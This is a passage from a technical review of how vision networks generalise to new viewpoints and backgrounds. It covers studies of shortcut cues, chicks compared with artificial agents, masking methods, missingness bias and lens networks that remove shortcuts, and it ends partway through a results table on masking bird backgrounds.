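The design also makes viewpoint a non-diagnostic cue. Suppose each car model appears from *k* of the five directions, and each direction shows *k* models. A network that recognises only the direction can narrow the answer to *k* models and guess correctly with probability 1/*k*, which is 50% when *k* is 2 and 25% when *k* is 4, compared with 20% for a random guess. Guessing this way always fails on held-out combinations, because the correct model never appeared from that direction in training. Adding combinations weakens this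 misleading cue as well as providing more information about how cars look from different sides. Masking could not easily remove the cue, because the direction affects the appearance of the whole car.

Madan and colleagues compared a shared network, which used the same convolutional layers to identify a car and its direction, with two separate networks, one for each task. On familiar combinations of car and direction, the shared network did as well as the separate ones or slightly better. On held-out combinations, the separate networks did much better. This may be partly because the layers that recognise the car in a shared network must also preserve its direction, which a separate category network can discard.

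Separate networks did much better than a widened shared network with eight times as many units, so their advantage did not come from having extra units. Accuracy on held-out combinations gradually fell as the two tasks shared more layers.

Some invariance can come from the architecture. The network's recognition of digits in positions held out of training depended on its final pooling step, which summarises each feature across the image. Without pooling, recognition fell to the baseline. Pooling handles shifts well because a shifted digit produces the same features elsewhere in the image. It doesn't help in the same way when an object turns, because the object then shows a different surface.

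### More viewpoints from the same number of images

In *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*, Luo and Müller (2025) rendered 1,544 three-dimensional objects from 32 categories to make four training sets of about 185,000 images each. The sets differed in how freely the camera could move around the object. A ResNet-18 trained on a single fixed viewpoint scored 99.3% on new images from that viewpoint but 15.6% on unseen viewpoints. Training on a narrow range of viewpoints raised the score on unseen viewpoints to 28.9%, and training on a wider range raised it to 62.2%.

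A network trained on the full range of viewpoints scored 93.0% on its own test images and 90.3% on the images showing viewpoints that the other networks had not seen in training. The 90.3% is not an out-of-distribution score, because the full range includes those viewpoints. Unlike Madan and colleagues, Luo and Müller did not report a control for how close the training views were to the test views, so closer training views may explain some of the rise from 15.6% to 62.2%.

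Each object appeared equally often in four virtual scenes, so the scene did not help predict the category, and masking the background would not have removed a predictive cue. The fixed-view network must have failed because of what it learned, or could not learn, about the objects themselves. A rule based on the object's outline from one angle could have contributed to the failure, as could the absence of other views.

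Luo and Müller also conclude that diverse viewpoints make a network more robust to image corruption such as blur. Their figures support this less clearly than the result on viewpoints. Under mild corruption, the fixed-view network scored 62.7% on familiar views and 7.6% on unseen ones, while the full-range network scored 37.1% and 34.4%. The full-range network was much better on the unseen views, but this was also true without corruption. On each network's familiar views, corruption lowered the full-range network's score by about 56 points and the fixed-view network's by about 37.

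Tests of pretrained models on unusual poses are harder to interpret than these experiments. Madan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which CNNs struggled with rotated or shifted images and with unusual 3D views. But a pose that looks strange to a person may occur in a large training set, and one that looks familiar may be rare for a particular object. A low score on overturned buses shows a weakness, but not whether the model hadn't seen the relevant views in training or relied on the wrong cue. The same problem arises with vision-language models. Madan and colleagues avoided it by training every network from scratch.

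### Selective and invariant units

A network can recognise a car from a new direction if some of its units respond strongly to that car and respond about equally from every direction. To find out why recognition fails, Madan and colleagues measured these two properties, selectivity and invariance, in the last convolutional layer of their networks.

Let *a*ᵢⱼ be a unit's average activity for category *i* at viewpoint *j*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The unit's preferred category is the one with the highest average activity across viewpoints. If *â* is that average and *ā* is the average for all other categories, the unit's selectivity is

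*S* = (*â* − *ā*) / (*â* + *ā*)

Its invariance depends on the difference between its highest and lowest activity for the preferred category:

*I* = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity)

The specialisation score is the geometric mean of the two, √(*S* × *I*). The table shows two invented units in a task with three viewpoints. The third viewpoint is held out for their preferred category.

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Other categories | *S* | *I* | Score |
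|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unit B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Unit B is nearly as selective as unit A and would be almost as useful on the first two views, but it does not respond at the third view.

A unit that is selective for category cannot also be invariant to category, so the two tasks need different units. In the shared networks, about half the units in this layer specialised in category and half in viewpoint. In the separate networks, every unit specialised in its network's task. Specialisation scores were higher in the separate networks and rose as the researchers added combinations to the training set, as did accuracy on held-out combinations.

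This agreement is partly expected, because the activity grid includes the held-out combinations. A high score partly means that the network already responds to those images as it does to familiar ones. The measurements describe how successful networks represent objects, but they do not explain why training produced that representation.

### Three ways to encourage invariance

Sakai and colleagues tried to produce such units by changing the training procedure. They used four datasets of digits, toy vehicles, rendered cars and household objects. For the first three, the held-out conditions were positions or orientations, and for the household objects they were lighting conditions. With three levels of diversity for each dataset, this gave 12 cases. The researchers tested three changes:

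- **Late stopping.** They trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training images, instead of 100. Accuracy on familiar conditions had levelled off by then, but accuracy on new conditions often continued to rise.
- **Batch-normalisation momentum.** Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activity with the help of a running average. At each step, the new average is (1 − β) times the current batch's mean plus β times the old average. With the default momentum of β = 0.99, each batch contributes 1%, and with β = 0.9 it contributes 10%. The default was too high in almost all cases.
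- **Invariance loss.** They took two images of the same category, measured the distance between the activities they produced in a late layer, and added a multiple of this distance to the usual loss. The network could lower the loss by responding similarly to both images.

Late stopping and the tuned momentum each raised average accuracy on new conditions in 9 of the 12 cases, and the invariance loss did so in 11. Late stopping produced the largest gain, 22.2 percentage points. But networks trained with all three changes together did worse than ordinarily trained networks in 7 of the 12 cases.

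Sakai and colleagues also trained a different network, WideResNet, on ten rendered car models seen from ten directions. Each model appeared in training from two directions at low diversity, five at medium and nine at high. The table gives the median accuracy over five runs on new combinations of model and direction.

| Training method | Two directions | Five directions | Nine directions |
|---|---|---|---|
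| Ordinary | 25.4% | 66.9% | 75.9% |
| Late stopping | 34.0% | 71.5% | 80.9% |
| Tuned momentum | 30.4% | 71.4% | 78.0% |
| Invariance loss | 30.9% | 69.8% | 79.9% |
| PGI | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| CMMD | 31.3% | 64.0% | 79.5% |

Training on more directions improved accuracy much more than changing the training method did. Going from two directions to five raised the accuracy of ordinary training by more than 40 points, while no other method beat ordinary training by more than 9 points with the same number of directions.

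PGI and CMMD are general methods for OOD recognition. As used here, both try to separate a category's images into those with a misleading feature and those without it, then encourage the model to respond similarly to both groups. PGI scored within about one point of ordinary training, and CMMD helped at two levels of diversity but not at the third. Such results would be expected if misleading features were only part of the problem. But the comparison is rough because the runs varied widely, with scores from 36.5% to 80.5% for ordinary training with nine directions.

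The researchers also chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring accuracy on new conditions, in a trial separate from the reported runs. They did the same for ordinary training, so the comparison is fair. But someone without images from the new viewpoints could not choose settings this way and might see smaller gains.

Selectivity and invariance again correlated with accuracy, at 0.891 across all cases. When one of the three changes raised the combined score for selectivity and invariance, accuracy on new conditions rose in 23 of 26 cases. But accuracy also rose in 6 of the 10 cases where the score did not. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism may explain these cases, or that their score may miss some forms of invariance. The invariance loss provides the best evidence that invariance contributes to recognition, because it acts directly on the units' responses.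 It raised the score in 10 cases, and accuracy improved in all of them.

### Newborn chicks and artificial agents

If another learner sees the same images and recognises the object from a new viewpoint, the images contained enough information for that kind of learner. Newborn chicks allow this comparison because researchers can control everything a chick sees from the time it hatches. Chicks also imprint on the first conspicuous object they see, becoming attached to it and staying close to it. Researchers can therefore test recognition by showing the familiar object on one screen and a new object on another, and measuring how much time the chick spends near each.

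*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) used data from chicks that had seen a single object rotating, always in front of the same background. At test, the chicks still preferred the familiar object on both the old background and a new one, and also when the experimenters had turned it by 30 or 60 degrees.

The researchers then built a virtual copy of the chamber and trained artificial agents in it. Each agent received images from a camera on its head and learned by reinforcement learning. The reward grew as the object filled more of the agent's view. Nearly all the agents learned to approach the object, but none solved the chicks' task. When both objects appeared on the familiar background, or both on a new one, the basic agents chose at chance level. They had learned to rely on the background, because the object always appeared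 in front of it during training and approaching either one earned the same reward.

Larger networks, a form of memory and ten times as much training did not change this. Late stopping did help in Sakai and colleagues' experiments, where the networks saw many objects under partly overlapping conditions. The agents saw only one object on one background, so longer training gave them no new information for separating the object from the background.

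Garimella and colleagues also tried a simulated sensor that detects only changes in brightness. When the observer is stationary, the sensor suppresses a stationary background and keeps a moving object, much like an automatic mask. Agents with this sensor still depended on the background, possibly because their own movement makes the background change too, so the sensor would no longer suppress it.

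Agents also failed when they used pretrained image encoders, including DINOv2 and Segment Anything, two widely used vision models from 2023. Parts of these encoders did separate the object from the background, so the researchers suspect that the agents had useful features but did not learn which ones to use. If so, this is the first cause of failure, and masking the background in training might have helped. The researchers suggest that chicks use motion to separate the object from the background, but the experiment did not test this directly.

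In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) removed the background cue by using chambers with white walls. For the first week, chicks saw one object rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. The test then showed that object from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new, beside an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. This was a conflict test because the unfamiliar object always appeared from the training viewpoint range, so in most trials it resembled the training images more closely, pixel by pixel, than the familiar object did.

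Eighty-seven percent of the chicks recognised their object across the new views, but only 5% of the 312 artificial agents did. Another 21% of the agents consistently preferred the unfamiliar object, which suggests that they had learned the appearance of one view. The remaining agents, almost three quarters, showed neither pattern. Many may not have learned a preference at all, since only 37% of the agents imprinted. The agents were rewarded only for novelty, not for approaching the object, so their low success rate reflects more than a failure to cope with new views.

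A plain background was therefore not enough to produce recognition from new viewpoints. The two experiments also differed in their rewards, networks and views, so comparing them does not show how much masking the background would have helped the agents in the first one.

### Why other networks matched the chicks

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021), reached a much more favourable conclusion about networks. They recorded what an agent would see while moving at random through the virtual chamber and removed the frames without an object. They then trained a ResNet-18 without labels on 10,000 images of one object from one range of viewpoints. Two of the training methods taught the network to respond similarly to altered versions of the same image, such as crops and mirror images.

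The chicks had scored 79% on familiar views and 69% on new ones. The networks trained with these two methods did at least as well as the chicks on new views. Lee and colleagues concluded that images of a single object can be enough to learn a representation that works across viewpoints.

The difference lies largely in what the networks had to do at test. Lee and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its output, using labelled images of both objects from 10, 2 or 1 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. The chicks had never seen the second object before the test and received no labels. With 10 ranges, the classifier saw both objects from most directions, so it could itself learn much of what was missing from the network's training. The test with one range is the closest to the chicks' situation, and the networks performed comparably there too.

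This procedure measures whether a network's features contain enough information to separate the objects. The agents had to select the relevant features themselves, form a preference and move towards the right screen. A network can have features that separate the objects and still fail at the agents' task, just as a ResNet can contain more information about shape than its decisions reflect.

Pak and colleagues take the earlier result as evidence that the agents' visual networks were not at fault, and look for the problem in memory, decision-making and action. But their agents had only two convolutional layers, while Lee and colleagues used an 18-layer ResNet and a different training method. Agents with larger and pretrained encoders also failed in Garimella and colleagues' experiments, which makes Pak and colleagues' explanation more plausible, although those agents had to deal with a background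 as well. Putting one of Lee's trained networks into an agent in the white chamber would be a more direct test.

Other learners may not be able to extract the same information from those images as the chicks did. Chicks may have evolved expectations about how objects move and turn. They also chose where to look and could have seen far more images than the networks. By Lee and colleagues' rough estimate, ten images per second would amount to 864,000 in a day.

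### Which features rats and networks use

A network that correctly recognises an object from several viewpoints may be using a different feature each time, such as a handle in one view and a shadow in another. These features would be of little help at a viewpoint where neither is visible.

Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025) used masking to investigate this in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*. They drew on earlier experiments in which rats learned to tell objects apart and then saw them partly covered by random masks. Over many trials, the rats' errors under different masks show which regions of the objects they use. In another experiment, random changes to the objects' structure served the same purpose.

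The researchers applied the same method to VGG-16, an older CNN that vision scientists often compare to animals. They blurred the images and added noise to imitate a rat's poor eyesight, and shifted and rotated them to imitate its head movements. Then they trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer. The middle layers were enough to account for the rats' recognition of objects that changed in size, position or rotation. Only the final layers reproduced the rats' tolerance of partly covered objects and outline drawings.

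The rats and VGG-16 differed more in their maps than in their accuracies. When an object's appearance changed, the rats relied on the same features more consistently than VGG-16 did. This fits the idea that responding the same way despite a change depends on finding a feature that survives it, but the comparison does not show that consistency caused the rats' success. The comparison also covers only one network, and the researchers trained only the classifiers on the rats' task, not VGG-16 itself.

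## How is a cue masked, and what does the mask itself reveal?

A mask meant to prevent a shortcut hides a cue that researchers already suspect, usually in the training images, whereas the masks in the rat experiments were random. A badly chosen mask can become a new cue, so researchers must decide carefully how to locate the original cue, what to put in its place, how many images to alter, and whether to alter the test images too.

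### From a suspected cue to a masked image

After choosing a cue, researchers must locate it in every image, either by drawing the region by hand or by using a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to an object. Upadhyay and colleagues gave the segmentation model SAM3 a short prompt for each dataset, such as the name of the species, and obtained usable masks for 457,238 of 484,674 annotated animals. When they compared the results with 400 hand-drawn masks, the median intersection over union (the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover) was 98.2%. Many of the rejected masks came from images with partly hidden animals, several animals or an unclear background, and the main evaluation left out images without an accepted mask. Leaving out such images from training would remove some of the hardest examples.

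The masked image is

*x*′ = *m* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ *c*

The masked image is *x*′ = *m* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ *c*, where *x* is the original image, *c* is a fill image of the same size, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask *m* is 1 at every pixel to keep and 0 at every pixel to hide. If the mask keeps a bird and the fill is a uniform grey with brightness 128, a bird pixel with brightness 200 stays at 1 × 200 + 0 × 128 = 200, while a background pixel with brightness 60 becomes 0 × 60 + 1 × 128 = 128. Swapping *m* and 1 − *m* hides the bird and keeps the background, as in a cue-alone test.

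Masking the background in only some of the training images can counteract gradient starvation. If the linear model has fully learned a background that always matches the label, only the masked images still produce the initial error signal of ½ for the bird's shape. Masking a share *r* of the images gives an average signal of *r*/2, so masking half of them restores half the initial gradient.

However, partial masking does not make the visible backgrounds less predictive of the label. In the worked example, the background still matches the label in 95% of the images that show it, so an ideal learner would give it the same weight as before. Removing this evidence from training would require masking every background.

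A network trained only on masked images may respond unpredictably to a full photograph, because it was never trained to ignore backgrounds. Masking the test images as well avoids this problem, but then the segmentation model has to run whenever someone uses the classifier, and its errors affect the result. Training on both masked and unmasked images prepares the network for both, but leaves the cue in some of the training images.

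### What different fills leave behind

Fills differ in how much of the hidden content they preserve and in what they add to the image.

| Fill | What remains of the hidden content | What the fill adds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Nothing inside the region | A flat area with a sharp outline |
| Random colours | Nothing inside the region | An unfamiliar pattern, usually with a visible outline |
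| Blur | Coarse colours and shapes | A blurred area, often with a softer outline |
| Inpainting | Whatever the surroundings make predictable | Generated content, possibly with artefacts |
| Another image's background | Nothing of the original background | A new background and a possible seam |

Blur can leave enough information to recognise the object. Jain, Salman and colleagues blurred entire ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell what they showed (*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, 2022).

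Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content, which can include the cue. Balasubramanian and Feizi's *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the example of a masked dog's snout, which the model may redraw because a snout is the most likely content there. Similarly, a model that fills in the scene around a cow might draw grass.

A background from another image can do more than a blank one because it can contradict the label. In the worked example, suppose researchers give a share *r* of the training images a background drawn at random from the two types. The background then matches the label with probability 0.95(1 − *r*) + 0.50*r*. If *r* is 50%, this is 72.5%, below the shape's 90%, so an ideal learner would follow the shape whenever the two disagree. Any share above about 11% would have the same effect. This assumes the composites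 look like ordinary photographs. If a visible seam distinguishes them, the learner can ignore the background in composites and still use it in other images.

### Masking the image or the feature maps

Researchers can also apply the mask inside the network. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) compares the usual method, which it calls early masking, with late masking. In late masking, the network processes the full image up to an intermediate layer, where the mask removes the features at background positions.

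Late masking avoids an artificial edge in the image, but the features that remain may already contain information about the background. In a convolutional network, each 3 × 3 filter combines a position with its immediate neighbours. After two such layers, a feature depends on a 5 × 5 area, and after ten layers on a 21 × 21 area, even without downsampling. A feature near the edge of the bird can therefore contain information about water ten pixels away. Early masking prevents this because it removes the water before the image enters the network.

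### A lens that searches for easy cues

Both methods require researchers to know which cue to mask. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) instead trained a second network, called a lens, to find and alter cues that make a task easy.

They worked with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from an artificial task that needs no human labels. In one such task, the network has to tell whether an image is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The hope is that it will learn about objects, but a line of text or a watermark also shows which way is up. Training with the lens works as follows:

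1. The lens receives an image and returns an altered version of the same size.
2. The main network performs the task on the altered image, and training adjusts its weights to lower the task loss.
3. Training adjusts the lens in the opposite direction, to raise the task loss.
4. A penalty on the difference between the two images keeps the lens from simply erasing everything.

In its basic form, the loss for the lens is

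−(task loss) + λ · (sum of squared pixel differences)

A larger λ penalizes changes more heavily, so the lens favors small changes that do the most damage to performance on the task. An easy cue is a good target for such changes, and once it no longer works, the main network has to use other features.

Minderer and colleagues first added an artificial shortcut to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The shortcut was an arrow in the corner of each image that showed the image's orientation. They trained a network on the rotation task, froze it, and then trained a simple classifier on its features to recognise the ten classes. Accuracy was 17.8% without the lens and 76.8% with it, compared with 81.8% for a network trained on images without the arrow. When the shortcut was a colour fringe across the whole image, the lens raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%.

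The gains were much smaller on ImageNet without artificial shortcuts. Across four self-supervised tasks, the lens improved accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 points, for example from 37.2% to 40.9% when the task was to put shuffled image tiles back in order. These figures use the best of five values of λ, which may slightly overstate the lens's benefit.

The easy cues that the lens finds may also be diagnostic. On the rotation task, it altered the eyes and noses of dogs as well as watermarks. Minderer and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance which of these features a later task will need. For most tasks, they therefore trained the main network on both altered and unaltered images, so that it could learn both easy and harder cues. They then joined the features that the network produced for the two versions of each image. Training on both versions also reduced the mismatch between altered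 and ordinary images. Features from the altered images alone still improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 to 3.6 points, so the gain did not depend on joining the two sets.

With SimCLR, a stronger self-supervised method, the lens lowered accuracy on ImageNet at every value of λ. SimCLR already blurs its training images and changes their colours, and the lens had learned to make similar changes. But on images where shape and texture conflict, the lens raised the share of decisions based on shape from 28.9% to over 40%. It also raised the average score on 19 other vision tasks from 48.8% to 51.5%.

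Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the lens to ordinary classification with human labels. They divided it into an attention network *A*, which selects the region to change, and a replacement network *R*, which draws the new content:

*I*′ = *A* · *R* + (1 − *A*) · *I*

This is the masking formula again, with *A* in place of 1 − *m* and *R* in place of the fill. Training determines both *A* and *R*. A penalty applies only when *A* covers more than a share ρ of the image. If ρ is 2.5%, a mask that covers 2% incurs no penalty, while one that covers 4% incurs a penalty proportional to the extra 1.5%.

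The researchers added shortcuts to training images and tested a ResNet-18 on clean ones. In CIFAR-10, either the colour or the position of a dot indicated the class. The ImageNet task was to tell geese from pelicans in greyscale photographs, with a logo or a large text watermark as the shortcut.

| Training images | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no shortcut | 75.1% | 76.7% |
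| CIFAR-10, coloured dot | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, dot position | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans, no shortcut | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, watermark | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens recoloured the dots when their colour was the cue and painted over them when their position was the cue. It helped least with the watermark, which stretched across the whole image. Müller and colleagues conclude that the lens does no harm when there is no shortcut. But with three runs per condition, they cannot rule out a loss of a few points on the geese and pelicans.

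They also found that training oscillated less when the classifier received an unaltered copy of each image. Without these copies, the classifier stopped using a shortcut once the lens had removed it, so training no longer rewarded the lens for removing it. The shortcut then returned, and the cycle repeated. The unaltered copies reduced these oscillations by keeping the classifier reliant on the shortcut.

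The method assumes that shortcuts are small and diagnostic features are spread out, and the researchers leave backgrounds and lighting to future work. The best ρ for the dot's position was about the share of the image that the dot covered. They found it by measuring accuracy on clean images, which someone with an unknown shortcut may not have. On chest X-rays, the lens removed text and markers from the corners, and maps of the classifier's attention shifted towards the lungs. But without a test set free of shortcuts, the researchers could not tell whether diagnosis improved.

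### Missingness bias

A mask is meant to remove information, but the network also processes whatever fills the masked area. Missingness bias is a systematic change in predictions caused by how an image represents missing content, rather than by the loss of that content.

Jain and colleagues showed that a mask can itself bias a model's predictions by blacking out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. When a quarter of each image was hidden, a ResNet-50's predictions were already largely unrelated to the image. With half hidden, the model predicted a few unrelated classes far too often, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Filling the squares with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour or random coloured pixels gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it.

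Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show how masking can mislead in medicine. A vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but its prediction changed to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. A test that removes cues would wrongly suggest that those parts contained important evidence.

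They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean images. If *q*ₖ is the share of masked images assigned to class *k* and *p*ₖ is the share of clean ones, the bias is

Σₖ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

If a model divides clean scans equally between two classes but labels 80% of masked scans healthy, the KL divergence of the masked class shares from the clean ones is 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.19. It would be zero if the shares stayed the same. The measure can miss errors that cancel out, because it only compares how often the model predicts each class.

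Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Training with the fill.** Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with half the squares in its training images blacked out. Hiding squares at test then changed its predictions much less often. Masking during training therefore makes the fill familiar, so missingness bias is mainly a problem for tests of networks that have never seen masked images.
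- **Dropping patches.** A vision transformer first turns each patch of an image into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of hidden patches, so no fill was necessary. The model usually kept its original prediction or chose a related class. Blacking out the patches worked less well, though still better than in a ResNet.
- **Correcting the outputs.** Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train a linear correction of its output scores, so that its prediction for a masked image matches its prediction for the full one. This is cheap, but it suits a search for shortcuts poorly, because the prediction for the full image may itself depend on a shortcut.
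- **Layer masking.** Balasubramanian and Feizi apply the mask again at every convolutional and pooling layer of a CNN.

In layer masking, some filters straddle the edge of the mask. If the hidden area contains zeros, these filters respond strongly to the abrupt change, as they would to an edge in the image. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore fill a narrow band inside the hidden area with the average of the neighbouring visible values, and repeat this until the band is as wide as the filter. The mask for the next layer keeps every position that received any visible input.

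They compared this with black and grey fills in a ResNet-50, hiding more and more squares. The table gives accuracy averaged over the whole range, from no squares hidden to all of them.

| Order of hiding | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.1% | 24.0% | 57.7% |
| Most relevant squares first | 34.0% | 37.4% | 48.4% |
| Least relevant squares first | 58.2% | 62.1% | 70.3% |

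Hiding random squares with black or grey fills lowered accuracy more than hiding the most relevant squares first. The researchers attribute this to the pattern of the mask, since scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword while the relevant squares tend to form one block. With layer masking, accuracy stayed above 70% even when half the squares were hidden at random.

The advantage depends on how the network was trained. The appendix to *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the test with a ResNet-50 trained on images that included grey patches. When random squares were hidden, grey fill averaged 72.3%, compared with 60.5% for layer masking.

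### When the outline gives away the class

A network can still learn from the shape of a mask even when the fill is familiar. *Masked Siamese ConvNets* (2022) warns that superficial features based on the masked areas can displace useful ones.

Consider images of three by three pixels that show either a bottle, which fills the middle column, or a plate, which fills the middle row. Background pixels have random values from 1 to 9, and researchers hide the object by setting its pixels to 0.

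| | Hidden bottle | Hidden plate |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 4, 0, 7 | 4, 2, 7 |
| Middle row | 3, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom row | 6, 0, 2 | 6, 8, 2 |

The mask removes every pixel of both objects, but a network can still identify every image by checking whether the zeros form a column or a row. Accuracy would then not drop after masking, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had been using the background.

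Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leakage with information theory. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *I* the information that one quantity provides about another. Then

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

The first term on the right is the information the image adds about the class when the mask is already known. The second is the information the mask gives about the class by itself, and the third is the information the mask would add when the image is already known.

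If bottles and plates are equally common, the class carries one bit of information. The background provides 0 bits about the class, and the mask provides 1. Zeros make the mask visible, so nothing is subtracted and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Filling the gap with random values from 1 to 9 instead would conceal where the mask was, so the mask's bit is subtracted and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Hiding both the middle row and the middle column in every image would also bring the total to 0 bits, because the mask would be the same for both classes, but it would hide more of the background.

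In real images, a mask alone can reveal almost as much about the class as the picture itself. Rong and colleagues used several standard methods to estimate which pixels in CIFAR-10 images mattered most to a classifier, then marked those pixels in black-and-white masks. A ResNet-18 trained only on the masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Such masks can contain more detail than an object's outline, so an ordinary segmentation mask may reveal less.

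Their solution is to fill hidden pixels in a way that is hard to detect. The method sets each hidden pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one), plus a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also hidden, it solves for all their values together. A small network could identify pixels with a fixed fill almost perfectly, but had much more difficulty identifying pixels filled this way.

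Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50 uses the outline of a hidden object. They hid the object in correctly classified photographs with a mask of exactly its shape. For comparison, they cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the mask's area but destroyed its outline. If the outline helps the network, accuracy with the intact mask should be higher than it would be from the surroundings alone.

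Of the three methods, layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the broken one, which suggests that it leaks the least information about shape. But the broken mask also uncovers parts of the object, so some of layer masking's higher score may reflect better use of what is visible. Differences between classes are clearer evidence of leakage, because black and grey fills preserved more accuracy for objects with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks. The colour of the fill contributed too, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. The colour could also mislead the network, which often mistook a prairie grouse under a black mask for a black grouse.

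After retraining with grey patches, the network coped well with large grey areas but still appeared to use the mask's outline to identify sunglasses and megaliths. A rectangular mask would hide the outline, but Balasubramanian and Feizi note that it might cover something that should stay visible, such as the nose below the sunglasses, and that a rectangle may itself suggest a box or a crate.

When a mask hides the background instead, the object's outline remains, and a flat fill can make it easier to extract. This may help a network tell bottles from plates, but it can strengthen a non-diagnostic cue when the task is to identify individual jaguars, so Upadhyay and colleagues also test silhouettes separately. The outline can also preserve information about the hidden background. A swimming duck's visible outline stops at the waterline, so it still indicates that the duck was swimming after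 a mask removes all the water. Changing the fill cannot remove this information because it is part of the outline.

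## When does masking improve recognition in new scenes and conditions?

A mask that leaves an outline behind can still help if it removes a cue that would later mislead the network. The best evidence comes from experiments where researchers masked a known cue and then changed that cue in the test images. Most of these experiments mask backgrounds, so their results depend partly on how well a background predicts the class by itself.

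### How much backgrounds predict

*Noise or Signal* measures how well a network trained only on backgrounds can classify ordinary photographs. It uses ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. The researchers covered the rectangle around each object with strips copied from the rest of the picture and trained a ResNet-50 on the resulting images. The network correctly classified 49.1% of ordinary photographs, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

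They also blacked out the objects in both training and test images. A network scored 54.3% when a black rectangle covered each object and 70.9% when the black area followed the object's outline. The outline probably explains part of this difference, although a closer-fitting mask also leaves more of the background visible.

Networks trained on ordinary photographs use the background even when the object is visible. Researchers searched for the most misleading backgrounds and, for 87.5% of the objects, found at least one that made a network predict the background's class. That figure is a worst case. In unaltered photographs, the background misled the network only about 3% of the time.

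The researchers then replaced the backgrounds in the training images. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50s, each trained on a different kind of image.

| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Background from own class | Background from random class | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 63.2% |
| Random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 74.9% |
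| Black backgrounds | 54.6% | 47.6% | 35.9% | 84.2% |

The network trained on ordinary photographs lost 20 points of accuracy when a random background replaced one from the right class. Training on random backgrounds eliminated this loss but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost 13 points. The two networks differed by just 2.5 points on composites with backgrounds from the right class, so most of the drop on ordinary photographs may have come from training only on composites rather than from the missing background information.

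These figures allow a rough estimate of when random backgrounds are worth using. Suppose a share *q* of the images to be classified are ordinary photographs and the rest have random backgrounds. The first network scores 86.0*q* + 53.6(1 − *q*) and the second 73.2*q* + 71.5(1 − *q*), so the second does better when *q* is below about 58%. If the images with suitable backgrounds are composites too, the threshold rises to about 88%.

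Training on black backgrounds had a very different effect. The network recognised 84.2% of objects on black, almost as many as the ordinary network recognised in full photographs. It recognised only 35.9% on random backgrounds, which it had never learned to ignore, far fewer than the network trained without masking.

Replacement backgrounds also have to be random. When the researchers paired each class with backgrounds from one specific other class, the network learned the new pairing. It scored 78.1% when the pairing held and 53.3% when the backgrounds were random.

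Training on about four times as many ordinary images also helped, raising accuracy on random backgrounds to 75.6%, higher than background replacement achieved with the smaller set. But accuracy was still 14 points lower when the background came from a random class instead of the correct one.

### Masking birds' backgrounds

*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* tests whether removing the background helps a network learn to recognise 200 bird species. The researchers trained on CUB, a dataset of ordinary bird photographs, and tested on new CUB photographs and on Waterbirds, which shows the same species on substituted backgrounds. They used ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a large image collection.

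The table gives results for medium-sized versions of both networks, with all weights trained on the bird images. The researchers applied early masking to the image itself, both in training and at test, and late masking to the features after the network's last stage.

| Network | Masking | Usual backgrounds | Substituted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | None | 89.6% | 76.2% |
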